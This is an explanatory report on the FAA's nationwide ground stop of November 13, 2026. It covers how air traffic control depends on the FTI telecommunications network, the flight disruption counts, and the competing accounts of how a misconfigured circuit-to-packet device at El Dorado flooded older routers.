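# The FAA nationwide ground stop of November 13, 2026 and the network failure behind it

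## What is a nationwide ground stop, and what network does air traffic control depend on?

On Friday, November 13, 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the US air traffic control system, ordered a nationwide ground stop, halting departures across the country. Radar and radio links had become unstable at 17 of its 22 en route centers, the facilities that handle aircraft between airports. The agency's first findings pointed to excessive data from equipment in El Dorado, Arkansas, and Amarillo, Texas. Over the next three weeks, the agency, the maker of the El Dorado equipment and the contractor that runs the agency's network, the FAA Telecommunications Infrastructure (FTI), gave explanations that did not match.

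### Ground stops

A ground stop keeps aircraft on the ground if they meet criteria that the FAA has set. Flights already in the air continue. The rules are in *Section 13. Ground Stop(s)* of the FAA's manual for air traffic facilities. The criteria can concern an airport, a block of airspace or the equipment on the aircraft. The FAA's first example is "all departures to San Francisco", which shows that a stop for one airport mostly holds planes at other airports, before they depart for it.

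A single facility can order a local ground stop if the problem lies wholly within its own area and should pass within 30 minutes. It must first notify the Air Traffic Control System Command Center, and it needs the center's approval to extend the stop past 30 minutes. The Command Center, which balances traffic against capacity for the whole country from Warrenton, Virginia, runs any larger stop. The FAA calls these stops "national", but the advisory announcing one must name an airport, and the stop may cover only flights bound for it. A nationwide stop, which holds departures everywhere, is much rarer.

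Ground stops normally come with little or no warning and are among the FAA's most restrictive tools, so its staff must consider less restrictive ones first. The FAA's *Air Traffic Control System Command Center (ATCSCC)* page lists several. Controllers can space aircraft a set number of miles apart along a route or reroute them around a problem. In a ground delay program, the Command Center gives each flight a later departure time so that planes arrive no faster than the airport can handle.

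A ground stop overrides all of these, and no aircraft may leave until whoever ordered the stop approves its release. A delayed departure time is useful only if someone at the destination can handle the flight when it arrives, so the FAA orders a stop when it can no longer count on that. The FAA tells its staff to use ground stops in situations such as snow-closed runways, sectors close to saturation, routes lost to severe weather, and facilities that cannot fully do their job because of unforeseen circumstances. The November 13 stop falls into the last category.

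Ground stops can cover anything from one airport to the whole country. The most common kind covers one airport. A stop can also cover one airline, usually because the airline has asked the FAA to hold its flights while it repairs its computers, although the manual does not list airlines among its criteria. Regional stops happen when a shared facility fails. In September 2025, a telecommunications failure at the Dallas approach control facility halted flights at both of the city's main airports for about five hours, according to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*. In January 2023, the FAA held all departing flights in the country for about 90 minutes after a pilot-alert system failed, as Texas Public Radio (2023) reported.

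None of these measures requires planes already in the air to land. Even during a nationwide ground stop, controllers still have to see and talk to every plane that was airborne when the order went out, using whatever equipment still works. On September 11, 2001, the FAA went further and ordered aircraft already flying to land.

### What an en route center does

Tower controllers handle the runways and nearby airspace, and approach controllers typically handle the next fifty miles or so. En route centers handle flights beyond that. FAA's *Jacksonville Air Route Traffic Control Center* page reports that the center covers about 160,000 square miles over parts of five states, up to 60,000 feet, and handles about 8,600 operations on an average day. It is one of 20 centers in the contiguous states. Some sources, such as AVweb's *Air Route Traffic Control*, count 22 because they include two centers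 outside those states.

Each center divides its airspace into sectors, each with its own radio frequency and one controller or a small team. On a typical team, the radar controller talks to the pilots, while an associate reads flight plans, looks for aircraft on conflicting paths and coordinates with neighboring sectors. When traffic thins out at night, the center merges sectors so fewer people can cover them.

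These controllers work in a room with no view of the traffic. All their information about a plane, including radar readings and radio calls, reaches them over telecommunications lines.

When a plane crosses southern Arkansas at 35,000 feet, a rotating long-range radar on the ground measures its direction and distance about once every twelve seconds. The plane's transponder, a small radio that answers the radar automatically, adds an identifying code and an altitude. Equipment at the radar site puts this information into a short digital message and sends it over a line to the center. There, a computer system named ERAM combines it with data from other radars and the satellite-derived positions that aircraft broadcast to produce a labeled target on the controller's screen. If the line is interrupted, the target becomes outdated or disappears, even though the radar and transponder are still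 working.

A radio call follows a similar path. Aircraft radios work roughly by line of sight, so a center cannot cover its territory from one antenna. FAA's *Section 3. En Route Procedures* describes how centers use remote transmitter and receiver sites, some of them several hundred miles away. When a pilot speaks on the sector's frequency, the nearest site receives the call, and a land line or microwave link carries the audio to the headset of the sector's controller. The reply returns over the same link to the site's transmitter. If the link fails, the controller and the sector's pilots cannot hear each other, even if their radios work.

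### FTI and the company that runs it

For decades the FAA built these links piecemeal, creating separate networks as new programs needed them. In 1986 it had 1.6 million miles of leased lines. Most of the traffic ran point to point, typically from a remote site to a hub such as an en route center.

FTI was meant to replace that patchwork. In July 2002 the FAA gave Harris Corporation a five-year contract worth $1.7 billion, which could grow to 15 years and $3.5 billion with every option, according to Route Fifty's *FAA taps Harris for telecom overhaul* (2002). Harris merged with L3 Technologies, another defense contractor, in 2019 and became L3Harris. L3Harris reports in its company profile *FAA Telecommunications Infrastructure (FTI) Program* (2025) that it combined twelve older networks into one. FTI now joins more than 4,400 FAA sites and delivers over 29,000 services, which are connections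 the FAA has ordered, such as the one between a radar and a center. The network carries clearances to pilots, radar returns, weather updates and calls between facilities (L3Harris, 2026).

L3Harris owns the network's equipment and leases the lines from telephone companies. The FAA owns neither and buys a service from L3Harris. For each connection, the FAA specifies how much delay it will accept and how reliable and secure the line must be, and L3Harris has to meet those requirements. The company also installs and manages the devices, and its operations center monitors more than 100,000 of them around the clock.

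L3Harris advertises availability of 99.99971 percent, which works out to an average of about a minute and a half of downtime per service per year. Because the figure is an average over thousands of services, it is little help in estimating the chance that many of them will fail together.

### Fixed circuits and packets

FTI carries traffic in two quite different ways, and the difference matters for nearly every account of what went wrong on November 13.

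The older way is time-division multiplexing (TDM), in which several streams of data share one line by taking turns in a fixed order. The FAA's *NG 6100.6* (2019), an order for the agency's programs to prepare to operate without TDM, explains that each stream gets an assigned position in a repeating frame, which the receiving end uses to separate the streams again. A T1 line, the standard American version, carries 8,000 frames per second, each with 24 slots of 8 bits. Each stream gets one slot per frame, or 64,000 bits per second, whether or not it has anything to send. This wastes capacity when a stream is idle, but the delay hardly varies and no other stream can take the slot.

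An Internet Protocol (IP) network does not reserve line capacity by default. It breaks data into packets, writes a destination address on each and sends them separately over lines that all the network's users share. FTI is a private network, so using IP does not put its traffic on the public internet. When a packet arrives at a router, the router looks up the address in a table of routes and passes the packet to the next router. If a line goes down, routers can send packets another way, which fixed circuits cannot do as easily. However, packets have to wait when a line is busy, and a router that runs out of room for them discards some.

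Most office software handles lost data by sending it again, but old air traffic equipment copes badly with the loss. The FAA explained in *TDM-to-IP Migration* (2015) that most of its radio links depend on a continuous signal between the center and the remote site. If a single packet holding 20 milliseconds of sound is lost, the link has to re-establish itself, which leaves controllers without that radio for two to four seconds. Equipment that relies on a steady clock signal can also drift out of sync and lose data.

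Telephone companies were phasing out TDM, so the FAA could not keep its old circuits indefinitely, though it had good reason to leave them alone. AT&T asked federal regulators in 2012 to let it begin moving to IP, and large carriers talked about ending the old services as early as 2020. In 2015, more than 90 percent of the roughly 23,000 services that the FAA bought through FTI still used TDM, including radar, radio and the voice lines between facilities.

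The FAA's *Time Division Multiplexing to Internet Protocol (TDM to IP)* page describes three ways to handle the transition. The agency can modernize the radar or radio system to use IP. It can keep the existing system and put a converter on the user's side of the connection. Or the network operator can do the conversion inside the network, so that the old equipment at each end works as if it still had its own circuit. In 2015 the FAA expected to rely heavily on converters if the carriers moved quickly, because replacing the systems would take longer and was not fully funded.

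A circuit-to-packet device converts the steady stream of bits from an old circuit into packets and sends them over the newer network. A matching device at the far end puts the packets back in order, holds a small reserve of them to smooth out uneven arrivals, and releases the bits at the original pace.

The device that L3Harris was installing at El Dorado was one of these, according to its maker, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns the Juniper brand. In an interview reported in the trade publication CRN (Burke, 2026, *CEO Antonio Neri Says HPE Circuit To Packet Device Worked ‘As Configured’*), HPE's chief executive, Antonio Neri, called it "a simple bridge" between TDM and IP and denied that it was a router. Federal officials have called it a router throughout. An Associated Press story in the Altoona Mirror, *FAA leader explains air disruption to Congress* (2026), also called it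 a router but compared it to a translator between old and new equipment, which is close to Neri's description of what it does.

### What changes when copper becomes fiber

In a copper-to-fiber conversion, L3Harris replaces a site's old copper telephone circuit with fiber. It uses satellite or wireless links where fiber is impractical, according to L3Harris' *FAA Telecommunications Infrastructure (FTI)* page. Fiber carries far more data than copper, and carriers still want to sell it.

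The radar or radio at the site may well stay the same, in which case its signals need converting before the new line can carry them. So the job often involves installing a new device on the end of the line, as well as the line itself, and configuring that device to work with older equipment elsewhere in the network.

Replacing TDM circuits can also change how far a problem spreads. TDM circuits run from point to point and carry signals physically separately from one another. The usual replacement, Carrier Ethernet, sends many customers' data through the same switches and keeps it apart only with labels. In 2015, the FAA worried that a carrier's mistake in setting up such a circuit could expose one user's traffic to another. That concern was about security, but a mistake can also spread further on a shared network.

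L3Harris describes its method as "build-then-switch." Technicians install the new line while the old one is still running, test the two in parallel, and move the traffic over during a quiet period with backup systems in place.

### Primary and backup lines

Important sites have a primary line that carries the traffic and a backup that takes over if the primary fails. FAA engineers must design radio facilities with redundancy and without single points of failure, to a degree that depends on how critical the service is. L3Harris has built paired fiber rings at 20 en route centers that enter and leave by different routes, so a digger that cuts one cable should not isolate the building.

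A second line helps only if it does not fail for the same reason as the first. With TDM, the FAA could name two circuits and have the carrier keep them on separate cables and equipment from end to end. With Carrier Ethernet, it could count on that separation only between the site and the last telephone exchange. Past that point the data may take any of several paths, and the agency expected to have little means of checking whether two supposedly independent lines shared a path.

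A backup can also fail when it is needed. After the Dallas stop in 2025, the FAA blamed L3Harris for not making sure that the redundant parts of the system worked, CBS News reported. A second line protects against losing the first, but it does much less against harmful traffic on a working line, because the backup leads into the same network. On November 13, El Dorado's primary line was the new fiber and its backup was copper.

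## What happened on November 13, and how many flights did it disrupt?

The fault began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, according to the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop*, a Q&A page published two days later. Radar data and radio calls began cutting in and out at en route centers across the country. The FAA did not know the cause that afternoon. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford later said that a contractor had accidentally set off the trouble while trying to solve a network problem, as Chappell reported in *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026).

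### From the fault to the restart

ABC News' *Timeline of the FAA nationwide ground stop* (2026) puts the first instability slightly later, at 3:36 p.m. At 3:54, the FAA's Command Center ordered all US airports to hold departures until further notice, citing "extraordinary circumstances" and safety. It was 12:54 p.m. on the West Coast, and Friday evening travel was picking up in the East. About 3,500 planes were in the air.

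In its first public statement, the FAA blamed communication problems at "multiple" en route centers, as Altman and Rogoway reported in *FAA Orders Ground Stop For All Flights Across The U.S* (2026). At 4:16 p.m., Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy wrote on X that the problem affected all of them. The FAA later put the number at 17 of the 22 en route centers. Duffy said the instability also involved approach control facilities, according to ABC News' *Nationwide ground stop lifted after more than 4 hours* (2026).

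At 5 p.m., Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told reporters that the network failure was a telecommunications problem and that the government had no reason to believe it threatened the country. By 7 p.m., three hours into the stop, airlines had canceled 3,719 flights and delayed 10,218, according to the flight-tracking company FlightAware.

The network stabilized once L3Harris blocked the El Dorado and Amarillo sites, Hanson explained in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026). The FAA lifted the stop at 8:15 p.m., and 15 minutes later Duffy and Mullin briefed reporters at the White House. Duffy blamed old equipment that had become overloaded with data. When a reporter asked what had been different about Friday, he said officials were still working out what had gone wrong. United Airlines said it was resuming operations, including some of that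 night's flights, according to ABC News' *FAA ground stop live updates* (2026).

### Four hours or five?

The ground stop lasted 4 hours and 21 minutes, from 3:54 to 8:15 p.m. The fault had started about 24 minutes before the FAA ordered the stop, and roughly 4 hours and 45 minutes before the stop ended.

Most of the disagreement between news reports comes from those 24 minutes and some rounding. ABC News wrote "more than four hours," which is right for the stop. CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* put the stop at about five hours, and Shepardson and Coster (2026), in *After days of flight disruptions, officials see system back to normal Monday*, wrote that the FAA had halted nearly all departures for "almost five hours." The last two figures fit the time from the fault to the restart better than the halt in departures.

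### What controllers lost and what kept working

Duffy told reporters that the failure was not a complete blackout. Radar and radio worked intermittently, and some radar feeds and radio frequencies stayed available during the halt, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Tallies 12,462 Flight Cancellations Amid U.S. Network Disruption* (2026), which summarized the FAA's answers.

Even a short gap in radar or radio service matters to an en route controller. An airliner cruising at 500 miles an hour covers more than eight miles in a minute, and controllers normally keep planes at the same altitude at least five nautical miles (about 5.8 miles) apart. If a radar feed freezes for a minute, a plane's position on the screen can be off by more than that distance. If the radio is also out, the controller cannot ask the pilot for a position or tell the pilot to turn.

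The FAA said all of the roughly 3,500 airborne planes landed safely. The feeds that still worked were probably much of the reason, because each center draws on several sources for a plane's position, and losing one does not necessarily remove the plane from the screen. The stop also helped because planes kept landing and almost none took off, which left controllers with fewer to handle.

Mullin said that the public was never in danger. The safe landings are good evidence that controllers and pilots coped, but the risk may still have been higher than usual. For 24 minutes after the fault began, until the ground stop was ordered, planes were still taking off into airspace where controllers could not fully rely on their radar or radios.

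### Why the FAA stopped every departure

The FAA said it issued the stop "out of an abundance of caution," and Bedford and Duffy repeated this on Saturday. The agency did not need to wait for a total failure, because a controller who might lose contact with a plane at any moment should not take on more planes.

That explains a stop at the 17 affected centers, but it doesn't obviously explain one at the other five. Geography is part of the reason. Only two of the 22 centers are outside the contiguous states, so the fault reached at least 15 of the 20 inside them. Long flights pass through several centers' airspace, so a plane that took off under a working center would often have entered an affected center's airspace within an hour.

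The FAA also knew too little at the time to stop only some departures. It would have needed to know which centers were unaffected and to expect them to stay that way. It had not found the cause, the symptoms came and went, and 22 minutes after the order the transportation secretary still believed that every center was affected. The count of 17 came later. If the FAA had had that count on Friday afternoon, it might have let some short flights go ahead inside the unaffected areas, but it would have risked the trouble spreading to them.

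Critical life-saving, law-enforcement and military flights continued under exceptions to the order, and the FAA said in its alert that it would handle inbound international flights case by case. Reuters' phrase "nearly all" departures is therefore more accurate than the "all flights" in many headlines.

### The weekend

On Saturday Duffy announced that all FAA systems were back to "full operations," as Phifer reported in *FAA back at "full operations" after Friday outage, Transportation Sec. says* (2026). Airlines were still recovering, and Bedford warned of up to 5,000 cancellations that day, or about one in eight of the roughly 41,000 scheduled flights. By 11:50 a.m. FlightAware showed more than 4,700 cancellations and 13,500 delays, including international flights.

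Bedford said on Saturday that airlines expected to be operating normally by the end of Sunday. Officials repeated that forecast on Sunday morning, according to AP's *FAA says air travel is safe as airlines clear backlog* (2026) and CBS News' *Flights expected to return to normal by Sunday night*. Duffy predicted in an ABC News interview that day that flights would return to normal on Sunday but that schedules would probably not recover fully until Monday. On Monday, officials expected the system to be back to normal that day, according to Shepardson and Coster's headline.

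### How four hours became three days

An airliner usually makes several flights a day, and each one depends on the flight before it. Suppose a plane is due to fly from Atlanta to Chicago in the afternoon, on to Denver in the evening, and out of Denver at six the next morning. If the stop holds it in Atlanta until 8:15 p.m., the Chicago passengers leave hours late and the airline may cancel the Denver leg. If it does, the plane is still in Chicago on Saturday morning, and the six o'clock flight from Denver has no aircraft, although nothing is wrong with the weather, the airport or air traffic control. A stop that runs into the evening does this to many planes at once, because the last flights of the day put aircraft in place for the next morning.

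Crews have the same problem, and the law also limits their hours. Federal rules cap the duty day of a two-pilot airline crew at 9 to 14 hours, depending on when it starts and how many flights it includes. Time spent waiting at the gate counts toward that limit. A crew with three hours left at 3:54 p.m. could not wait out the stop and then fly. Pilots also need at least ten hours of rest before their next duty, so a crew that finished very late on Friday could not take an early flight on Saturday. Airlines keep reserve crews, but not enough to replace a large share of their pilots in one night.

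The restart was also slow. Airports can handle only so many takeoffs and landings an hour, so they could not clear more than four hours of delayed departures at once. Passengers from canceled flights needed seats on later flights that were already partly full. Duffy said on Friday night that it would take "some time to unwind what's happened this afternoon."

Flight cuts in November 2025 give a rough idea of how far disruption can spread. The Department of Transportation ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 airports, and Casey calculated in *FAA Cuts Show Steep Mid-November Disruptions* that a 10 percent cut would remove 2,187 flights in a day. Some industry estimates of the total impact were higher, at 3,500 to 4,000 flights a day, because airlines would have to move aircraft, reassign crews and revise their schedules. Unlike on November 13, 2026, the airlines had notice of those cuts and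 could choose which flights to drop.

### The competing counts

Published totals differ by a factor of two or more, mostly because they cover different periods or mix cancellations with delays. ABC News reported FlightAware's running counts, and the FAA gave its own total. Other figures come from CRN, from the Reuters report *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (The Straits Times, 2026), and from Richardson's *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure* (FOX 26 Houston, 2026).

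| Who gave the figure | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| FlightAware | 9,132 cancellations and 7,030 delays | Friday |
| FlightAware | 12,506 cancellations | Friday and early Saturday |
| FAA | 12,462 cancellations | No stated dates; includes some that the stop did not directly cause |
| CRN | Nearly 10,000 cancellations | Probably Friday alone |
| Reuters | More than 18,000 disrupted flights and 1.5 million passengers | Three days; no definition of "disrupted" |
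| FOX 26 Houston | Nearly 20,000 cancellations | No stated dates or source |

FlightAware's Friday count is the best measure of the first day. Between 7 p.m. and the end of the day, cancellations more than doubled and delayed flights fell by about 3,000, probably because airlines canceled flights they had first hoped to run late. A count from early evening therefore greatly understates the disruption.

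CRN's figure looks like the same day's total, rounded up. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Over 22,000 US Flights Canceled or Delayed After FAA Ground Stop* (2026) also gave roughly 10,000 cancellations and 7,000 delays for Friday. The remaining flights in its headline total, about 5,000, match the number of cancellations Bedford expected on Saturday.

The FAA's total of 12,462 cancellations includes 9,082 by major airlines and the rest by smaller operators. The agency cautioned that the stop did not directly cause all of them. Airlines cancel some flights every day for weather or mechanical trouble, and the total includes those. But it may also be too low for the weekend as a whole. It is within 50 of FlightAware's count from early Saturday, and airlines cancelled more than a thousand more flights later that morning. The most likely explanation is that the FAA's total covers Friday and only part of Saturday.

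Reuters' figure of 18,000 is harder to interpret. It cannot include every delay, because FlightAware had already counted more than 20,000 cancellations and delays by early Saturday. It could be a three-day total of cancellations or leave out shorter delays. Richardson's figure of nearly 20,000 might be a similar total for several days, but it is the weakest of the six because it has no dates or source. It is certainly not a count of Friday's cancellations, which were less than half as many.

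Reuters' figure of 1.5 million passengers is also an estimate. It works out to about 83 people for each of the 18,000 flights Reuters reported, which is plausible for a mix of large and regional jets. ABC News wrote that the stop had stranded "millions" of passengers but gave no count.

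## How could equipment at one remote site overwhelm a national network?

The FAA's El Dorado site is a radio facility, so a failure there should have cut controllers off from only the radio channels it carries. Instead, a new device at the site sent connection attempts into the rest of FTI faster than older equipment could handle them. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave the fullest account of how this happened in testimony to a House subcommittee on December 1. ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) reports that he presented it as a preliminary root cause. L3Harris and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy describe the cause differently, but both also say that too many messages overwhelmed the network.

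### From a failed installation to a flood

Bedford testified that L3Harris technicians first tried to install the device on October 21 and failed. When they tried again on November 13, he said, the device "couldn't configure itself properly" because the site's primary fiber line had a fault. It is unclear whether the same fault caused the first failure.

The technician went ahead with the installation without knowing about the fault, which was discovered only later. "He ultimately forced it through," Bedford testified, according to the Altoona Mirror. That could mean, for example, that he overrode a warning, entered settings by hand or put the device into service before its setup was complete. Inexperience is an unlikely explanation. Officials described the technician as an Air Force veteran who had done the same work many times, according to ABC News' *FAA leader to face Congress as contractor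 says incompatible routers caused nationwide* (2026).

Network devices commonly exchange messages with their neighbors when they start up, to learn which lines work and what is at the other end. A damaged line can cause more trouble at this stage than a dead one, because if only some messages get through, a device may keep starting an exchange it cannot finish. Bedford's description fits that pattern, although he did not describe the exchange in detail.

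In Bedford's account, the forced configuration then set off "a cascending event", in effect on the site's backup copper line. One likely reason is that the copper still worked. L3Harris keeps the old line running while it installs a new one, so a device that could not communicate properly over the fiber may still have had a way into the rest of FTI.

Bedford then described "a flooding of signaling across our network." In telecommunications, signaling usually means the messages that equipment exchanges to set up and manage connections, not the voice or radar data those connections carry. If Bedford meant that, his description matches the FAA's initial findings. The agency found that the Arkansas device sent thousands of connection attempts to older equipment shortly after activation, according to NewsTalk 1320 KWHN's *FAA Ground Stop Blamed On Router Incompatibility* (2026).

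A second device, at a radar site in Amarillo, behaved similarly, for reasons that remain unexplained. Ryan (2026) reported in *Data Surge Linked to Nationwide FAA Outage* that L3Harris had finished similar work there about three weeks earlier. TechSpot's *How one malfunctioning router in Arkansas grounded every flight in America* (2026) quotes an official describing "two places that were actually pinging our network at a very high rate."

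### Why a few hundred attempts a second can be too many

The FAA counted about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, or 200 to 250 a second. Tow (2026) noted in *Airplanes Removed from the Sky*, an essay from two days after the ground stop, that this rate is not extraordinary for modern network equipment.

The attempts probably carried little data, too. Their size is not public, but if each one took up 64 bytes, the smallest message that standard Ethernet allows, 250 a second would come to 128,000 bits per second, enough to fill two of the 24 slots on a T1 line. That could crowd a low-capacity line to a remote site, but it could not fill the main lines of a national network unless something multiplied it.

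However, the work a message causes does not depend only on its size. Tow pointed out that processing connection requests or routing updates can burden equipment quite differently from forwarding packets. After forwarding an ordinary packet, a router usually keeps no record of it. A request to open a connection with the router itself takes more work, because the router's main processor has to read the request, set aside memory for the connection, send a reply and start a timer. If the other end never completes the connection, that memory stays in use until the timer runs out.

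If a router kept each unfinished record for 30 seconds, 200 to 250 attempts a second would leave it holding 6,000 to 7,500 of them. If it had room for only 1,000, it would fill up in four or five seconds and then have to turn away genuine connections too. The 30 seconds and the 1,000 are invented for illustration. Attackers have used this effect since the 1990s to knock servers offline with fairly little traffic, and a misconfigured device can do the same by accident. TechSpot's *Two routers that couldn't work together disrupted 18,000 US flights* (2026) gave this explanation for how such a load can block legitimate traffic.

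A router can also run out of processing time. Suppose an old router can process 150 connection attempts a second. This number is also invented, because the real capacity of the FAA's equipment is not public. The table shows what happens if the router queues every attempt and handles them in order.

| Attempts arriving per second | Growth of the queue per second | Queue after one minute | Wait for the next message to arrive |
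|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | Almost none |
| 200 | 50 | 3,000 | 20 seconds |
| 250 | 100 | 6,000 | 40 seconds |

The router can handle 100 attempts a second indefinitely, but at 200 it falls further behind every second. After the 24 minutes between the start of the fault and the ground stop, the queue would hold 72,000 to 144,000 attempts. A real router would run out of memory long before that and start discarding messages, including ones it needed.

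A network can also seem healthy until shortly before it fails. The router in this example could handle one site sending 125 attempts a second, but two such sites would overload it. Successful installations elsewhere are therefore weak evidence of how much spare capacity the older equipment had.

A long queue can also create new traffic. Routers often send each other short, regular messages to confirm that a connection is still up. If a router receives none for a set time, it treats the connection as dead and tries to reopen it. In the example, a confirmation that arrives after a minute of flooding waits up to 40 seconds. If the time limit is 30 seconds, the neighboring router drops a working connection and sends a request to reopen it, which joins the same queue. Bedford may have meant something like this by "cascading," but he did not go into that much detail.

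### Copying and looping

Network engineers use "flooding" for both a normal operation and a failure. In normal flooding, a device sends a copy of a message out on every line except the one it arrived on. Switches do this when they have no record of where a destination is, and some routers do it to distribute route changes. Flooding becomes a failure when copies arrive faster than the receiving equipment can process them. L3Harris put "flooding" in quotation marks in the statement that Burke (2026) reported in *L3Harris Technologies*. The company may have meant the technical sense, with the copying itself out of control.

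A broadcast goes to every device on its part of the network. Multicast is more selective, because the sender addresses a message to a group. The sender transmits the message once, and network equipment copies it wherever the paths to the group's members split. Both methods save capacity when many receivers need the same data, but they also let one small site cause far more traffic than its own line could carry.

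Suppose El Dorado sent 250 attempts a second to a multicast group with 20 members. The site's line would still carry 250 a second, but the network would deliver 5,000 copies a second. If every member replied to every copy, another 5,000 messages a second would head back toward El Dorado. The group size of 20 is invented, and the number of devices that received the real messages is not public.

HPE's chief executive, Antonio Neri, confirmed that the El Dorado device had multicasting enabled and told Burke that it "was not necessary for this use case." That is plausible because the device was meant to replace a fixed circuit, which usually connects only two points. The FAA's actions also point to this feature. Duffy said in an ABC News interview on November 15 that the network had 69 of these devices and that "we've stopped their ability to broadcast," as Ryan reported. Officials used the term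 broadcasting and Neri used multicasting, but they were probably describing the same setting or closely related ones.

*FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation* (Burke, 2026) cites an unnamed source with knowledge of the incident who said the feature should have been off because the device was communicating with 20-year-old Cisco routers. Cisco made much of the older equipment on the network.

Duffy gave a further detail on December 2, when he told senators that a misconfigured router had caused a "loop of data." Newsday's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* (2026) also quoted him blaming the "overloading and looping of data." In a network loop, a message returns to a device it has already passed through and travels the same path again.

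The harm a loop does depends on whether anything removes the messages. An IP packet carries a counter, often initially set to 64, and each router that forwards the packet lowers it by one. A router discards the packet when the counter reaches zero. If 250 packets a second enter a loop between two routers and each packet makes 64 hops, the pair must handle 16,000 packets a second. That load is 64 times the original stream, but it stops growing.

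Ordinary Ethernet messages carry no such counter, so they can circulate until someone breaks the loop or the equipment starts dropping them. If one trip around the loop takes a hundredth of a second, each message passes every device 100 times a second. If 250 new messages enter each second, 2,500 are circulating after ten seconds, and each device would have to handle 250,000 a second. If devices also copy the messages, so that their number doubles with every trip, one message becomes 1,024 after ten trips, or a tenth of a second.

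A loop was physically possible at El Dorado because its fiber and copper lines both led into the same network. Networks with spare lines usually prevent loops by keeping one path on standby, and the equipment selects the active path by exchanging messages over both. Fiber often has a separate strand for each direction, so a fault can stop traffic one way and leave the other working. The equipment may then treat the primary line as failed and open the backup, even though the primary still carries traffic in one direction. Network engineers have long known that this can cause loops. Such a failure at El Dorado would connect the faulty fiber and copper backup that Bedford described with the loop that Duffy described, but this explanation is only conjecture.

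The FAA's count is some evidence against a runaway loop. A loop with nothing to remove the messages should have produced a count that climbed rapidly, perhaps into the hundreds of thousands a second. A fairly steady 200 to 250 looks more like equipment repeating failed requests on a timer. A loop is still possible if the FAA counted only the original attempts, not the copies. Duffy may also have used "looping" to mean that a device kept trying the same thing.

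### Old routers and new ones

According to Burke, Duffy said in a CNBC interview on November 16 that the newer routers "didn't go down." He blamed old Cisco "servers," which "were flooded and started to give us inconsistency in our network." Bedford called them routers, which is probably the better word.

The Cisco equipment dates from 2001 to 2006, so it was 20 to 25 years old at the time of the failure. Routers of that age have slow processors and little memory by current standards, and connection attempts use up both. The exact model is uncertain. Bedford's published remarks refer to replacing "2,000 Cisco 600 routers," but this may be a mishearing of "Cisco 2600," a series of office routers that Cisco sold in those years. Cisco's 600 series consisted mainly of small devices for home and small-office internet connections. If Bedford was misheard, the 2,000 is part of a model number and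 not a count of routers.

Duffy's statement makes technical sense, but no published measurements support it, and he made it while asking Congress for $50 billion to replace old equipment. The newer devices might also have stayed up because few of the messages went to them. Two of the newer devices were the sources of the flood.

Tow doubted that old age explained the failure. A defective TDM circuit does not ordinarily generate traffic that spreads through a national packet network, and the trouble seems to have begun when L3Harris added newer IP equipment to an older network. This is a good argument against blaming copper wires or TDM circuits, but a weaker one against Duffy's point about the Cisco routers, because a flood of packets can overwhelm a router. The routers' age may explain why 250 attempts a second were too many for them, but not why the attempts began.

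### How the flood reached the control rooms

Controllers reported intermittent radar and communications signals, at times on both their primary and backup lines, according to ABC News. Both lines can depend on the same routers, so a flood of connection attempts can disrupt both at once.

The FAA has maintained that the surge destabilized older TDM equipment, Burke reported. The agency has not traced each step, but the way the network carries TDM signals suggests how it could happen. When flooded routers delay or discard packets, the device that rebuilds the steady stream of bits uses up its small reserve of bits. As the FAA had warned, one lost packet can then silence a radio link for two to four seconds.

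At that rate, losing even a small share of packets causes frequent outages. A radio channel that sends a packet every 20 milliseconds sends 50 a second. If the network loses one packet in every 1,000 (another invented figure), the channel loses one about every 20 seconds. If each loss silences the channel for two to four seconds, it would be out for between a tenth and a sixth of the time.

This would also explain why the failure was patchy. An overloaded router still passes some traffic, and which packets it drops can change from moment to moment. The frequencies and radar feeds that worked throughout may have run over equipment that the flood did not reach.

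Bedford told the House subcommittee he was surprised that installing one device at a remote site could have such an effect. Tow thought how this could happen was the more important engineering question. A "failure domain" is everything that a single fault can take down, and a remote radio site should have a small one. Networks can enforce this by limiting how many connection attempts they accept from each site. In the example above, a limit of 10 a second would have held El Dorado and Amarillo to 20 between them, far below the old router's capacity of 150. Whether FTI had such limits is not public, but if it did, they did not contain the flood.

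### What happened when L3Harris blocked the two sites

The instability ended once L3Harris isolated El Dorado and Amarillo from the rest of the network, but finding them took most of the afternoon and evening. The FAA said it also disabled "the functionality of the originating Juniper routers" and then, as a precaution, the same function on more than 60 others (Burke and Narcisi, 2026, *FAA Stops Installation of HPE Juniper Routers In Wake Of Ground Stop*).

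Blocking the source of a flood can restore service without repairs to the overloaded equipment. In the earlier example, the router had 6,000 attempts in its queue after a minute at the higher rate. If the flood stops and normal traffic brings 50 attempts a second, the router can process another 100 a second from the queue and clear it in one minute. The radio and radar links can then reconnect.

The recovery is strong evidence that traffic from at least one of the two sites was keeping the network unstable. It also makes a loop in the middle of the network less likely, because messages circulating there with nothing to remove them would have continued after L3Harris cut off the two sites. A loop that ran through El Dorado is still possible, since the cutoff would have stopped it. Because the network recovered with both sites blocked, the recovery does not show whether blocking only one would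 have been enough.

It also doesn't explain why the function caused trouble, a gap Tow noted in the decision to disable it elsewhere. Officials said L3Harris had installed the same kind of device at least 68 times without problems. The decision to disable the function as a precaution suggests that it was on at many of those sites. If so, it was not enough to start a flood by itself, and something else at El Dorado must have mattered. The obvious candidates are the faulty fiber, the copper backup and the forced configuration. L3Harris likewise said that the copper-to-fiber upgrade had "compounded" an incompatibility between two types of router.

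### The missing technical details

The protocol, or set of rules the devices follow to communicate, is not public, so "connection attempt" could mean several things. Neri said the device connects old circuits to IP and to MPLS, which uses short labels to send packets along preset paths. Equipment on MPLS networks often exchanges signaling messages to set up those paths, so the attempts may have been requests to rebuild a circuit's path. They could also have been ordinary requests to open a connection, or attempts by routers to establish contact with their neighbors. Each kind would put a different load on the old equipment.

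The companies have not disclosed the exact models either. HPE has identified its device only as a "Circuit to Packet platform," and L3Harris has not named its two incompatible types of router. Burke reported that HPE also denies making the router for which L3Harris has requested a software change. Without the models and their software versions, outside engineers cannot test in a laboratory whether the same combination causes a flood.

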